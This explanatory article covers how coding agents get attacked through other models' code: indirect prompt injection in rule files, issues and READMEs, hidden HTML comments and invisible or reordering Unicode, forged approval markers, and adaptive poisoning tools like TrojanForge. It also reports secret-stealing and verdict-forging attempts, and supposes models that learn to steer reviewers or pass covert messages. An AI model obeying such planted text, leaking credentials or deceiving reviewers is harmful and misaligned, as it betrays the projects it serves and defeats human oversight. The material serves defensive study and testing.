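# Security risks when AI systems read, run or learn from code written by other AI systems

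## How code written by one model reaches another

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a growing share of new software, and other language models increasingly read it. One model's code may pass to a second model for review, then to an automated job that builds and publishes it, and eventually to a developer who collects it to train a new model. Each handover can pass on something harmful, such as a malicious command, a sentence that a model mistakes for an order, or a careless habit. So can handovers of comments, documentation, package lists, configuration files and bug reports, which, like code, remain after the session in which a model wrote them. The word "artefact" covers all of these.

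### Agents, repositories, packages and CI

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a software project, edit its files and run commands. Earlier code assistants mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, but an agent can produce a whole proposed change from a task described in plain words (Robbes and Matricon, *Agentic Much?*, 2026). The model repeatedly asks for a file or runs a command, and each result is added to its context, the text it uses to choose its next step. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues stress in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) that this lets an agent explore a project by itself. Someone who asks for one new function therefore does not know in advance which files the agent will open.

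A shared repository stores the project's files and their history. Each recorded change is a commit, and a pull request is a request to merge commits into the main version. Changes are usually reviewed there. Most programs also depend on packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish in public registries. A package manager downloads the packages named in a list in the repository, so one wrong name can make it download a stranger's code.

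Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests software whenever its repository changes. Some CI jobs also publish the result to a registry, which requires a credential, a secret token that proves the upload comes from the project's owners. GitHub, which hosts the largest collection of repositories, estimates that a single upload of commits can cause thousands of further reads by CI and code-scanning systems, as Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*.

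### How much code models write

Agents started over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. A Japanese account of the same data, @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, adds that GitHub excluded the bots it could identify and counted pull requests that began as an agent's draft, about 110 million that month. A person may have rewritten the draft, so the percentage is not a share of lines of code. Of the pull requests involving an agent, 90% reached the main version within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest.

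In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 12,794 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and commits that name an agent as co-author. The projects were all created after late August 2025, and each had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. At least 71.8% had traces of agents, compared with 26.5% of older projects. Among the new projects with agent files, about 42% had an agent's help in more than a fifth of their commits. The true figures are probably higher, because this method misses agents that leave no trace. But AI tools are heavily over-represented among the new projects, so these projects are a poor guide to software such as a bank's internal systems.

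Companies report higher figures for themselves. Google says 75% of its new code is generated by AI and then reviewed by human developers, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. These figures are hard to compare because some companies count new code, while others count shipped code or any work in which AI assisted, as Thubron points out in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*.

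### An example pipeline

Suppose a small company publishes a library that unpacks compressed archives. It asks agent A to add support for another archive format. Agent A writes a module (a file of code that does one job) with comments, a test and a usage note, adds one entry to the package list, and opens a pull request. Agent B reviews the pull request and approves it. Agent C, running in a CI job, then installs the packages, builds the library, runs the tests, reads the logs when something fails, and uploads the new version with the company's release credential. The repository is public, and some months later a model developer collects it, along with millions of others, as training data.

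The company is fictional, but its division of labour is common. Kumari describes developers who have one agent fix a bug while another builds a feature and a third checks existing code.

Agent A's module can affect a later system in four ways. A machine can run it, a model can follow instructions in it, a model can imitate it, and a developer can train a model on it.

| Point in the pipeline | Route | What could go wrong |
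|---|---|---|
| Agent B reads the pull request | Obedience | B follows a comment with a request to skip the file, and approves it |
| Agent C's job installs, builds and tests | Execution | A test sends the release credential to a stranger |
| Agent C reads the logs and usage note | Obedience | C follows an instruction in them and publishes an altered version |
| Agent A later writes a similar module | Imitation | The new module repeats a missing safety check from the old one |
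| A developer trains a model on the repository | Training | The new model tends to leave out the same check for all its users |

### What must be true for harm to follow

Execution is the most familiar route and needs no AI at the receiving end. The payload, the part of the artefact that does the damage, is code. A machine has to run it in a process with access to something worth attacking, such as a credential or a network connection. If the company keeps its release credential out of the job that runs the tests, a malicious test can't steal the credential from that job.

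Code can also run earlier than people expect. Some package managers run a package's setup script during installation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a poisoned project configuration file could run code before the developer had typed a prompt or seen the dialog that asks whether to trust the project. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites this flaw as CVE-2025-65099, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

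When an attack relies on a model's obedience, the payload is a written instruction. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads for its work, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. The article explains why this works by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack.

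Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, for example, the name field of a web form, and a poorly written program inserts it into its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database engine never interprets the name as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of every opened file as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token from all of them.

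Developers try to separate instructions from outside text by putting the outside text between tags, training models to give priority to the user's instructions, and running detectors over incoming text. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection. That argument does not establish how often a particular model follows injected instructions, which only tests can show.

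For harm to follow by this route, the text must reach the model's context, the model must act on it, and the model must have a tool that can do the damage. The model's tools therefore limit how much harm is possible. According to David C, a designer should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If agent B can only post comments and approvals, the worst outcome is a bad approval, whereas agent C could send a malicious release to every customer.

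Liu and colleagues tested whether injected text leads coding assistants to run real commands. They loaded a poisoned rule file, a file of project guidance for agents, into Cursor and GitHub Copilot, gave the assistant an ordinary coding task and recorded which commands it ran. Across 314 payloads, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The models dated from 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Rule files also favour the attacker because agents normally take instructions from them. An agent is probably less likely to follow instructions in a comment deep inside a source file.

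The same researchers found that even without a terminal, the assistant could still write malicious system calls into source files, which the developer would later run in the normal course of work. In the example pipeline, agent A would obey an instruction and agent C's job would execute the resulting code, so a defence at agent A that checks only for suspicious commands would miss the attack.

Agents read existing code partly to match it, so they can copy a security flaw without any hostile instruction or malicious code. Suppose agent A's unpacking module doesn't check the file names inside an archive, so a crafted archive can overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. When the company asks for a second module, the agent opens the first, follows its structure and leaves out the check again. Harm follows if the agent reads the flawed code, the new task is similar enough for the flaw to carry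 over, the agent copies the pattern instead of working out a safe one, and an attacker can reach the flaw.

In a recent study, Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the repository. The share of secure implementations was on average 35.4% lower when that code was insecure than when it was secure. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the effect is not limited to older models. Resemblance also mattered, since in a separate set of web-application tasks, neighbouring code made only a small difference when its flaws could not apply to the new task.

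The training route is the slowest. A developer has to collect the artefact, the artefact has to pass the developer's filtering, and it has to be common or distinctive enough to change what the new model learns. The learned habit then has to show up when people use that model. One module among millions will usually change nothing measurable. But if the model does learn a habit, it reaches all the model's users, and deleting the original file no longer helps. Developers can collect model-written text from users of coding assistants as well as from public repositories. According to a notice beside GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science*, from 24 April the company trains its models on inputs, model-written outputs and code snippets from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out.

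### Three sources of harm

The route describes how harm arrives. Where it began is a separate matter, and there are three possibilities.

An outsider may plant malicious instructions or code without access to any model, as long as they can write where an agent reads or publish what a CI job installs. Most of the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues list are openings an attacker could have used, not recorded attacks. They also cite a scan of real registries by the security company Snyk, which examined 3,984 agent skills (shared instruction packs that developers install to extend an agent) and found critical security problems in 13.4%. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware, so their makers relied both on agents obeying instructions and on machines running code.

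Harm can also arise by accident. Agent A might leave out the check on file names, or add a plausible-sounding package that does not exist to the package list. An outsider can then exploit the mistake, for example by noticing the invented name and registering a malicious package under it.

The third possible source is the writing model itself. In this case, training has left the model with a tendency to produce the payload, so the harm comes from neither an outsider nor a simple mistake. For instance, if training had rewarded agent A whenever a reviewer accepted its work, agent A might have learned to write comments that steer agent B towards approval. A model might also pass information to a later model through a covert channel, a way of communicating through something not meant to carry messages, such as the choice of variable names.

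If a check on file names is missing, the finished file often does not show whether an intruder removed it, agent A left it out by mistake or agent A had learned to leave it out. Sun and colleagues studied only unintended flaws, but they note that deliberately planted ones would spread by the same mechanism. Repeating the task many times under different conditions can help distinguish a mistake from a tendency. If agent A writes its persuasive comments only when its input indicates that another model will review them, the comments are probably not a mistake.

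The choice of defence depends on the source. Restricting who can write to the repository keeps out many outsiders, but it doesn't protect against agent A, which has permission to write there. Having agent B review the code helps catch accidental mistakes, but less so if A and B run on the same model, because B may then miss what A missed.

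## Listing which agents read which text

Each route in the example pipeline starts when a machine or a model takes in something that another party wrote, so securing the pipeline begins with an inventory. For each kind of artefact, the inventory lists who can write it, which agent reads it, what that agent can do, and whether a person looking at it sees the same text as the agent.

### Making the inventory

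On GitHub, who can write a text and whose agents read it depend on where it is posted. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory page of the repository. Visitors' agents read it, for example when a developer asks an assistant to add the library to a program. Anyone with an account can write an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the project's page, and the maintainers' agents read it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), of the security company Radware, point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the likely victims of hostile text are therefore visitors if it is in a README and the project if it is in an issue.

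An inventory of which agent reads which text can start with the workflow files, which define what events start a job on GitHub's CI service and what the job does. These files also show which text goes into an agent's prompt. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examines 1,033 AI-assisted building blocks for such workflows, distinguishes text that reaches an agent's prompt from text that shapes the agent's output and so reaches a later script. If an agent reads an issue and writes a label, and a script then acts on the label, whoever wrote the issue has some influence over the script, so the inventory needs entries for both the issue and the label.

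Besides a publishing credential, the machine that runs a CI job may hold cloud credentials and a token for the repository. An agent's access to these secrets depends on each of its tools, as Microsoft (2026) found with the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub workflows. Anthropic had isolated the tool for running commands and removed the secrets from its environment, but the tool for reading files ran outside that isolation. Microsoft's researchers injected text that made the agent open a system file containing the job's secrets, including its Anthropic key. Anthropic blocked access to such files in May 2026. An inventory that listed only the agent's ability to read files would not have shown that it could reach these secrets.

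Tools that look harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. Microsoft describes an issue-handling bot that could search a repository, read files and open pull requests. Someone without write access to the repository disguised an attack as a request for "diagnostic telemetry" and gave the bot exact steps. The bot added a malicious image tag to a documentation page and proposed the change. Microsoft believes this was a trial run on a copy of a larger project.

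An agent's privileges may depend on who starts it. GitHub's Copilot Chat runs with the permissions of the user asking the question, so a hidden comment in a pull request could lead it to leak code from that user's private repositories, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*. GitHub has fixed that flaw. The Copilot cloud agent, which works on tasks by itself, needs a separate entry because it has different limits. Only users with write access can start it, and GitHub withholds everyone else's comments from it. It can push to a single branch but can't approve or merge pull requests.

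If the example company accepts issues and pull requests from the public, its inventory looks like this:

| Artefact | Who can write it | Which agent reads it | What that agent can do | Does a person see the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments on them | Anyone with a GitHub account | A, when asked to fix an issue | Edit files, run commands, open pull requests | Not on the web page, which leaves out HTML comments |
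| Pull request descriptions | Agent A and outside contributors | B | Comment and approve | Not on the web page |
| Code and code comments | Agent A, and outsiders through pull requests | B in review, A in later tasks | B can approve, A can edit and run commands | Mostly, except for invisible and reordering characters |
| Instruction file (a rule file such as AGENTS.md) | Anyone whose change to it reaches the main version | A, B and C | Everything the three can do, including publishing | Mostly, with the same exceptions |
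| READMEs of other packages | Strangers | A, when it uses a package | Edit files, run commands, open pull requests | Not on the web page |
| Package list | Agent A | C, whose job installs the packages | Publish a release | Yes, but the list contains only names, not the packages' code |
| Build and test logs | Any code that runs in the job, including packages | C, when something fails | Publish a release | Only if someone opens the log |

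Agent C reads the build log when a build fails, so a hostile package can print an instruction to the log and then make the build fail. The logs are easy to overlook because the company's own job produces them.

### Text that people do not see

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because the difference may not be visible on the reviewer's screen.

The simplest method uses HTML comments. People write issues, pull requests and READMEs in Markdown, a plain-text notation that GitHub converts into a web page. Anything between the marks `<!--` and `-->` is left off the page, but most agents receive the original Markdown. In July 2026, someone opened an issue in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The visible text was an ordinary report about special characters in API keys, but according to Nakibly and Babo, a hidden comment told the project's duplicate-detection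 agent that it was in "maintenance verification mode" and should run a command. The command would have put an encoded copy of the workflow's GitHub token in a variable whose name resembled the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed the variable would have leaked the token, and GitHub's automatic masking of secrets would not have recognised it.

Styling can hide text too. An author can colour a mathematical formula to match the page, or use web styling to set a font size of zero. GitHub strips such styling from a README, but package registries, documentation sites and previews in code editors may apply it, so the same file can look different depending on where someone views it.

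Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, also includes characters that take up no space on the screen and can hide a message. One block, the tag characters, has an invisible counterpart for each English letter, so a twelve-character message becomes twelve invisible characters. Another method writes each letter as eight binary digits and uses two different zero-width characters for 0 and 1, so the same message becomes 96 invisible characters.

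A model that receives these characters may not decode them. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid an instruction in trivia questions and checked whether five models gave the hidden answer. They gave it at most 1.1% of the time without tools or hints, and 0 to 11% of the time with a tool for running Python but no hints. With both the tool and the decoding rules, the most susceptible models gave it 98 to 100% of the time. An attacker who controls only one document would often fail, but could supply the rules if they can also write part of the prompt. Graves tested GPT-5.2 and several Claude models from the 4 series, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

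Invisible characters can also carry code for a machine to run. Aikido, a security company, found commits to JavaScript projects on GitHub that made ordinary documentation updates and small improvements while adding a hidden payload to the end of a file.

The reordering characters instead leave every word visible but display it in the wrong place. Unicode needs them for text that mixes languages written in opposite directions, such as English and Arabic. Putting them around the letters a, b and c can make the screen show c, b, a while the file still stores a, b, c. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed how to use them to write programs that look safe to a reviewer and do something else when run. Most programming languages reject stray control characters in the code itself but allow them in comments and quoted text, so the attacker puts them there and arranges the displayed line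 to look like valid code.

Boucher and Anderson produced working attacks in 12 languages, including C, Java and Rust. One of their examples is a Python function meant to subtract money from a bank account. The word "return" appears on screen to be inside a comment, but in the file the comment ends before that word, so Python executes it and leaves the function before subtracting anything. In another example, a check for administrator rights looks active but is inside a comment, so the program never performs it.

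Only the person sees the altered order, because the compiler and a reading agent both receive the text in its stored order. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) concludes that when a coding agent asks permission to run a command, the user may approve a command different from the one shown on the screen.

At Boucher and Anderson's request, GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for unclosed reordering characters in comments and quoted text. It found 7,444 commits, and 98.8% of the results were harmless, such as malformed strings in right-to-left languages. The rest used related techniques and included a test file for a security scanner and deliberately obscured JavaScript, which is not always malicious. GitHub ran the search before the attack was public, so the results are weak evidence about its use since then.

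Whether a reviewer would notice now depends on the software. After the disclosure, GitHub and the editor Visual Studio Code began to display reordering characters, and the Rust compiler began to reject them. The Java team left the problem to code editors. In May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a warning for files with hidden Unicode text, which it says AI in particular may interpret differently from how the file looks. For the inventory, checking for hidden text is more reliable than guessing whether a reviewer would see it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw file with a cleaned copy and raising an alert wherever the cleaning removed control characters. Issues and READMEs can be checked in a similar way, by comparing the raw Markdown with the rendered page.

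### A census of GitHub

Nakibly and Babo measured how much hidden text on GitHub is meant for AI systems in a census published in November 2026. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million. To cover earlier months, as well as comments and reviews, they added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of events on GitHub. The archive is a sparse sample, and in August 2026 it held roughly 2% of the issues in the complete collection.

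The census covers only text on public GitHub that a person reading the page would not see. It also does not examine source code, commit messages or instruction files, so its totals are a minimum.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, after removal of known bots' markers | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model flags them, with orders to include doubtful cases | 34,448 |
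| A stronger model keeps them | 13,141 |
| Hidden text does not come entirely from a project's template | 5,251 |
| Manual review confirms text directed at an AI | 2,281 |

The template step removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects have a template for new issues and pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies it into every new item. A line that a maintainer wrote once can therefore appear in hundreds of items under the names of people who didn't write it.

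The manual review showed that 17% of the 13,141 items that survived both models were real findings. After the template step, 1,019 items still had the stronger model's "attack" label, but only 32 of them (about 3%) were attacks. Nakibly and Babo found another 11 attacks under a different label only by reading them. They could not recover attacks that the models had already discarded, so the number of missed attacks is unknown.

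Searching for suspicious phrases did no better. Nakibly and Babo matched 3,721 phrases against a month of GitHub text. After removing the output of review tools and text by repository owners, they had 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Many were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", and others were security reports that quoted an attack. Phrase searches work poorly on GitHub partly because many people there discuss prompt injection.

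The 2,281 findings came from 435 repositories and amount to 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo sorted them by whom the text would harm. They counted text as an attack if it tried to turn another party's agent against that party's interests, whoever wrote it. For example, a maintainer who tells the project's own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking it.

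By this definition, 43 findings were attacks. Another 345 were defensive. For example, the template of OpenHands, a coding-agent project, forbids agents to edit the section where a person vouches for the testing. In 374 cases the text steered what an AI wrote, often by setting the language or tone of a team's own review agent. One of these, in a pull request to the project pandas-stubs, was a complete work plan headed "invisible to human reviewers". The plan was not hostile, but agents reviewing the pull request read text that the human reviewers did not see. The remaining 1,519 findings were markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents.

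Hidden text in READMEs served a different mix of purposes. Among the two million repositories with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), 107 had READMEs with hidden text directed at AI systems. The text steered an agent's output in 80 of them, was defensive in 23, and was an attack in 4. Those 4 contained two distinct attacks, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. One instructed any language model reading the page to buy a cryptocurrency token. Nakibly and Babo also scanned the READMEs of 250,000 newly created repositories and found no attacks.

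Of the 107 README findings, 105 used HTML comments. Only one used invisible Unicode, the technique favoured in many published demonstrations. That one contained an instruction for models to praise a named contributor's commits. Nakibly and Babo conclude that invisible Unicode plays a negligible role in practice. Their evidence is good for READMEs but weak for issues, pull requests and comments, where their detector looked only for HTML comments.

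### What the attacks tried to do

The 43 attacks amount to one in every 3.3 million items, but 24 of them addressed a specific agent that the project was running, most often one that sorts new issues. Thirty-nine were in issues, which any account can open, and 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine contained the names of the agent's real tools or output fields, which an attacker could learn only by reading the project's workflow files.

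Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, as in the Gemini CLI issue. Sixteen tried to use the agent for the attacker's benefit. Eleven of those came from a single account, which posted bait issues in its own repositories telling any agent that worked on them to star and follow the account first. Another of the sixteen targeted a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent build the features that players request. One player's request for a new command contained hidden text asking for a secret award of a million points.

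The remaining eight attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict. In Microsoft's agent-framework repository, a hidden note claimed that an issue had already passed review and told the sorting agent to output `allow_triage=true`, the value the next step checks for. This would have let untrusted input past the agent meant to block it.

Some of these attackers may be security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that a payload ran, and several targeted companies that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo still count these attacks because the same services can receive real secrets. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 texts were still online and unchanged, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent that later searches old issues can still read it.

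The census counts attempted attacks, but the public text alone does not show whether they worked, so Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline. They gave five models the title and raw text of each item, a short prompt for the relevant kind of agent, and mock tools that recorded requests without carrying them out. Each model answered once with the HTML comments in place and once with them removed.

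Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out an injected instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, did so in 8 of the 43 cases. It followed 4 of the 8 instructions to forge a verdict and 4 of the 19 instructions to steal secrets. This result matters because a small, fast model is an obvious choice for an agent that has to read every new issue.

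A model that resisted all 43 attacks may still be vulnerable. It faced each attack only once, but an attacker can keep trying, and no successes in 43 tries is compatible with a true success rate of a few per cent. The prompts only approximated those of the real projects, and the attacks were whatever people happened to have posted. Liu and colleagues' purpose-built payloads succeeded much more often, though against older models. Part of the resistance also came from models not doing the job. Opus returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet none to 16, so a project using them would have been safe from those attacks but left with unsorted issues.

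With the HTML comments removed, no model complied with any attack. This was almost guaranteed, since the model no longer received the instruction, but it confirms that the hidden text caused the compliance and that a simple filter would have stopped all 43. GitHub already applies this filter to its Copilot cloud agent. However, the filter also removes the hidden comments that projects write on purpose, which are much more common.

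### Markers between a project's own agents

Nakibly and Babo had not planned to look for coordination markers, but during the manual review they noticed that many projects were using hidden comments to pass messages between their own agents. To count a marker, they required evidence that the project had written it and that an AI model, or a script in the project's agent pipeline, read it. They discarded 526 markers that only conventional bots or automated checks read, and 502 for which they found no reader.

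The remaining 1,519 markers came from 178 projects. Owners, members, collaborators and project leads posted 94% of them, and the projects' own bots posted another 3%. A model reads 986 of the markers as instructions, and a script parses the other 533.

Most of them, 1,084, pass between agents. For example, the project aidevops runs several agents that take work from the same list of issues, and it must keep two agents from starting on the same one. To claim an issue, an agent posts a hidden comment with the word `DISPATCH_CLAIM`, a random number, its name and the time. It then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. Elsewhere, a script reads a hidden label to decide which of several Copilot agents should take a task.

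A further 354 markers contain instructions from a maintainer or a template to the project's AI, and in 81 cases an automated workflow posts the instructions. One such workflow posts a command to an AI reviewer under the heading "AUTOMATED INSTRUCTION - MUST EXECUTE". Many prompt injections look like this, and the stronger classifier had labeled 101 coordination markers as "attack" before the manual review.

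Between June and September 2026, hidden text directed at AI systems rose from 7.0 to 15.4 findings per million new issues and pull requests. Coordination markers rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million, and the number of projects using them grew from 11 to 69. All other uses combined stood at about five per million in both June and September, although they were higher in August. Attacks had no clear trend.

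These are mostly small projects built around agents. The median repository has a single star, and the five largest users account for 56% of the markers, so the figures do not represent established software projects in general. Almost half of the markers were in comments, which the census covered only through the archive, so the true number is probably much higher.

Anyone who can comment in the public thread can forge a marker, because markers are plain text and their format can be copied. The random number in an aidevops claim does not prevent this, since a stranger can invent one too. If the agents do not check who posted a claim, a stranger could claim every new issue and leave all the agents waiting for a worker that does not exist.

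A forged approval would be worse. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check, with text such as `VERDICT: APPROVE` or `gate-bypassed`. More than half belong to a single family of tools. Some projects therefore already record permissions as text that an outsider could type. Whether a forged marker would work depends on whether the software that reads it checks who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo did not inspect the code for such checks.

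They also found no attack that copied a marker already in use. Microsoft's agent-framework was the only repository with both attacks and coordination markers, and the forged note there used a format the attacker had invented. The design creates a risk that attackers could forge a working marker, but there is no recorded case so far.

The example company could create this risk if, for convenience, it had agent B record its approval in a hidden comment and had agent C's job publish a release when it found one. The inventory would then need another row listing anyone who can comment on the pull request as a possible writer, agent C as the reader, and publishing as the privilege. The row would also note that a person looking at the page can't see the comment. Unless the job checks who wrote the comment, an attacker could forge the approval without having to deceive agent B.

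## Testing whether an agent obeys instructions in a repository

The inventory shows what agent A reads and what it can do, but not how often it would follow an instruction that someone planted in a file or an issue. The company can learn that only by testing the agent, and several easy mistakes in testing make an agent look safer than it is.

### Designing the test

A tester copies the repository into an isolated container and gives the agent an ordinary task there, such as adding a usage example to the documentation. One of the files needed for the task contains a planted instruction to do something harmless and easy to detect, such as creating an empty file with a random name. The agent would never choose that name by itself, so if the file appears, the agent followed the instruction. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate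 a web browser, uses invented ID numbers and web addresses ending in .test, which nobody can register.

The marker action should resemble the harm the company fears. An agent that creates an empty file on request might still refuse to send a password to a stranger, because that request looks more suspicious. To test for theft, the tester can plant a fake credential and set up a local server that takes the place of the attacker's and records whatever arrives.

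Each run needs separate scores for whether the agent noticed the planted text, obeyed it and told the user, because an agent can do any one of these without the others. In a run from *INFUSE* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing documentation when it opened a file of sample requests containing an instruction to enable remote access. It identified the injection in its recorded reasoning and continued writing the documentation. This counts as noticing without obeying, but the user never learns that the repository contains an attack unless the agent also mentions the text in its answer.

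A test should score obedience by what the agent did, since an agent may repeat an instruction without carrying it out. *MetaPI* (2026) describes an attack meant to make an agent copy a system file while it repaired a program. Over eight rounds of refinement, the judge rejected attempts in which the agent only wrote the command into a file as a comment, and counted a success only when a command made the copy. In the successful run the agent also completed the repair, so a tester who checked only the user's task would have found nothing wrong.

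The tester also runs the same task without the planted instruction, to check whether the marker appears anyway and whether the instruction is what causes a refusal. In the GitHub replay, one model still returned no answer to 4 items and another to 6 after Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text, so the visible text apparently caused this. The tester records whether the agent opened the file, because an agent that didn't read the instruction can't be counted as having resisted it.

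### What zero successes can show

Suppose the agent obeys in none of *n* independent runs. If its true probability of obeying is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for large *n*.

| Runs, all without a success | Upper 95% bound on the true rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 further attempts, if the true rate equals the bound |
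|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 95% |
| 43 | 6.7% | 75% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

An agent that obeys the instructions about one time in seven could therefore still produce 20 clean runs. Three hundred clean runs are much better evidence, but an attacker who can open 20 issues might still have a fair chance of getting an agent with that record to obey at least once.

The bound applies only to the conditions tested, so if all 300 runs used one sentence in one file, it holds only for that sentence in that file. Varying the task, the file and the wording makes the result more general, but the average can then be low even if one combination works nearly every time. No number of runs with a fixed attack gives a bound for an attacker who changes the attack after each failure.

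### Attacks that adapt to the agent

*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrojanForge, an attack program that takes a clean repository, a normal development task and a malicious goal. It then searches for a poisoned version of the repository that the target agent will run without recognising the danger.

TrojanForge begins by giving the target agent the task in the clean repository and working out which code runs, since a payload in unused code would do nothing. A reviewing agent, which uses the same model as the target, then ranks places in that code by how suspicious they look, and TrojanForge picks from the least suspicious. It plants up to four differently disguised payloads and runs the target agent on each version. If all of them fail, it turns the reasons for detection into requirements for the next round. For example, if a function name gave away its purpose,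 the next round must use ordinary business names. TrojanForge runs at most three rounds and saves successful disguises for later repositories.

One disguise hid the payload in a chain of 1,000 almost identical functions, which the agent ran without inspecting them all. Another put it 440 lines away from the code that the user wanted changed. A third surrounded it with a false audit record, so it appeared to have passed a security review. In most cases the payload is code that runs during the task, so TrojanForge mainly tests whether an agent notices danger. Only a few disguises depend on the agent obeying written instructions.

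Yang and colleagues checked the effects of each attack without using a model as a judge. They counted theft only if a planted secret reached the attacker's mailbox during the run, and destruction only if a registered file had disappeared or changed. As a control, they ran the same tasks on 80 clean repositories, and none set off the checks.

The researchers used 136 repositories and four goals: stealing secrets, destroying files, replacing security settings and planting a backdoor (a hidden way in for later use). They tested four harnesses, which are the software that gives a model its tools and runs its working loop. TrojanForge succeeded for 384 of 536 combinations of repository and goal, or 72%. Planting a backdoor worked in 96% of repositories, and stealing secrets worked in 56%.

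These rates are for an attacker who can keep trying. TrojanForge could make up to 12 attempts on each repository, and it took 1,072 trials to produce 74 repositories that leaked secrets. A single poisoned file would succeed much less often.

Adapting the attack made it much more effective. When a payload was put in a random place with one untested disguise, DeepSeek V4-Flash, running in DeepSeek's own harness, leaked secrets in 2.9% of repositories and destroyed files in none of 34. With the full method, the same agent leaked secrets in 76.5% and destroyed files in 44.1%. Even the upper bound for zero in 34, 8.4%, is far below 44.1%, so a tester who relied on the simple attack would have badly underestimated the risk from the adaptive one.

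The 384 poisoned repositories make up TrojanBench, which Yang and colleagues replayed on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GLM-5.3 in the OpenClaw harness had the lowest overall attack success rate, 25.5%. Because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some agent, these percentages are useful for comparing agents but do not estimate how often an arbitrary poisoned repository would succeed.

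### How the user's request changes the result

The same payload can succeed or fail depending on what the user asks the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and varied the user's request. They made two poisoned versions of each of 20 real repositories, one with the malicious code directly in a setup or test file and one in which that file called a script elsewhere. They combined these with four tasks, four ways of phrasing the request and three sets of supporting instructions, for 1,920 runs. Almost all the main results come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4.

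An attack was counted as successful if a local server received the planted data. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had warned the user. In a check of 192 runs, the human reviewers and the judge each found 20 warnings but disagreed on six runs.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
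| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The attack succeeded more than five times as often when the agent ran tests as when it fixed a bug. Zhu and colleagues checked whether the agent had opened the poisoned file more often when running tests. In runs without supporting instructions, it opened the file less often when running tests (72.3%) than when installing the project (86.4%). When it did open the file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of the test runs and 26.4% of the installations. They attribute this difference to the agent inspecting a setup file before using it but treating a test file as something to execute.

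Some attacks succeeded even though the agent never opened the poisoned file, because the test runner or package manager executed it. Based on the published rates, this happened in 12 of the 71 successful attacks during test runs and 11 of the 48 during installation. More careful reading by the model could not have stopped these attacks.

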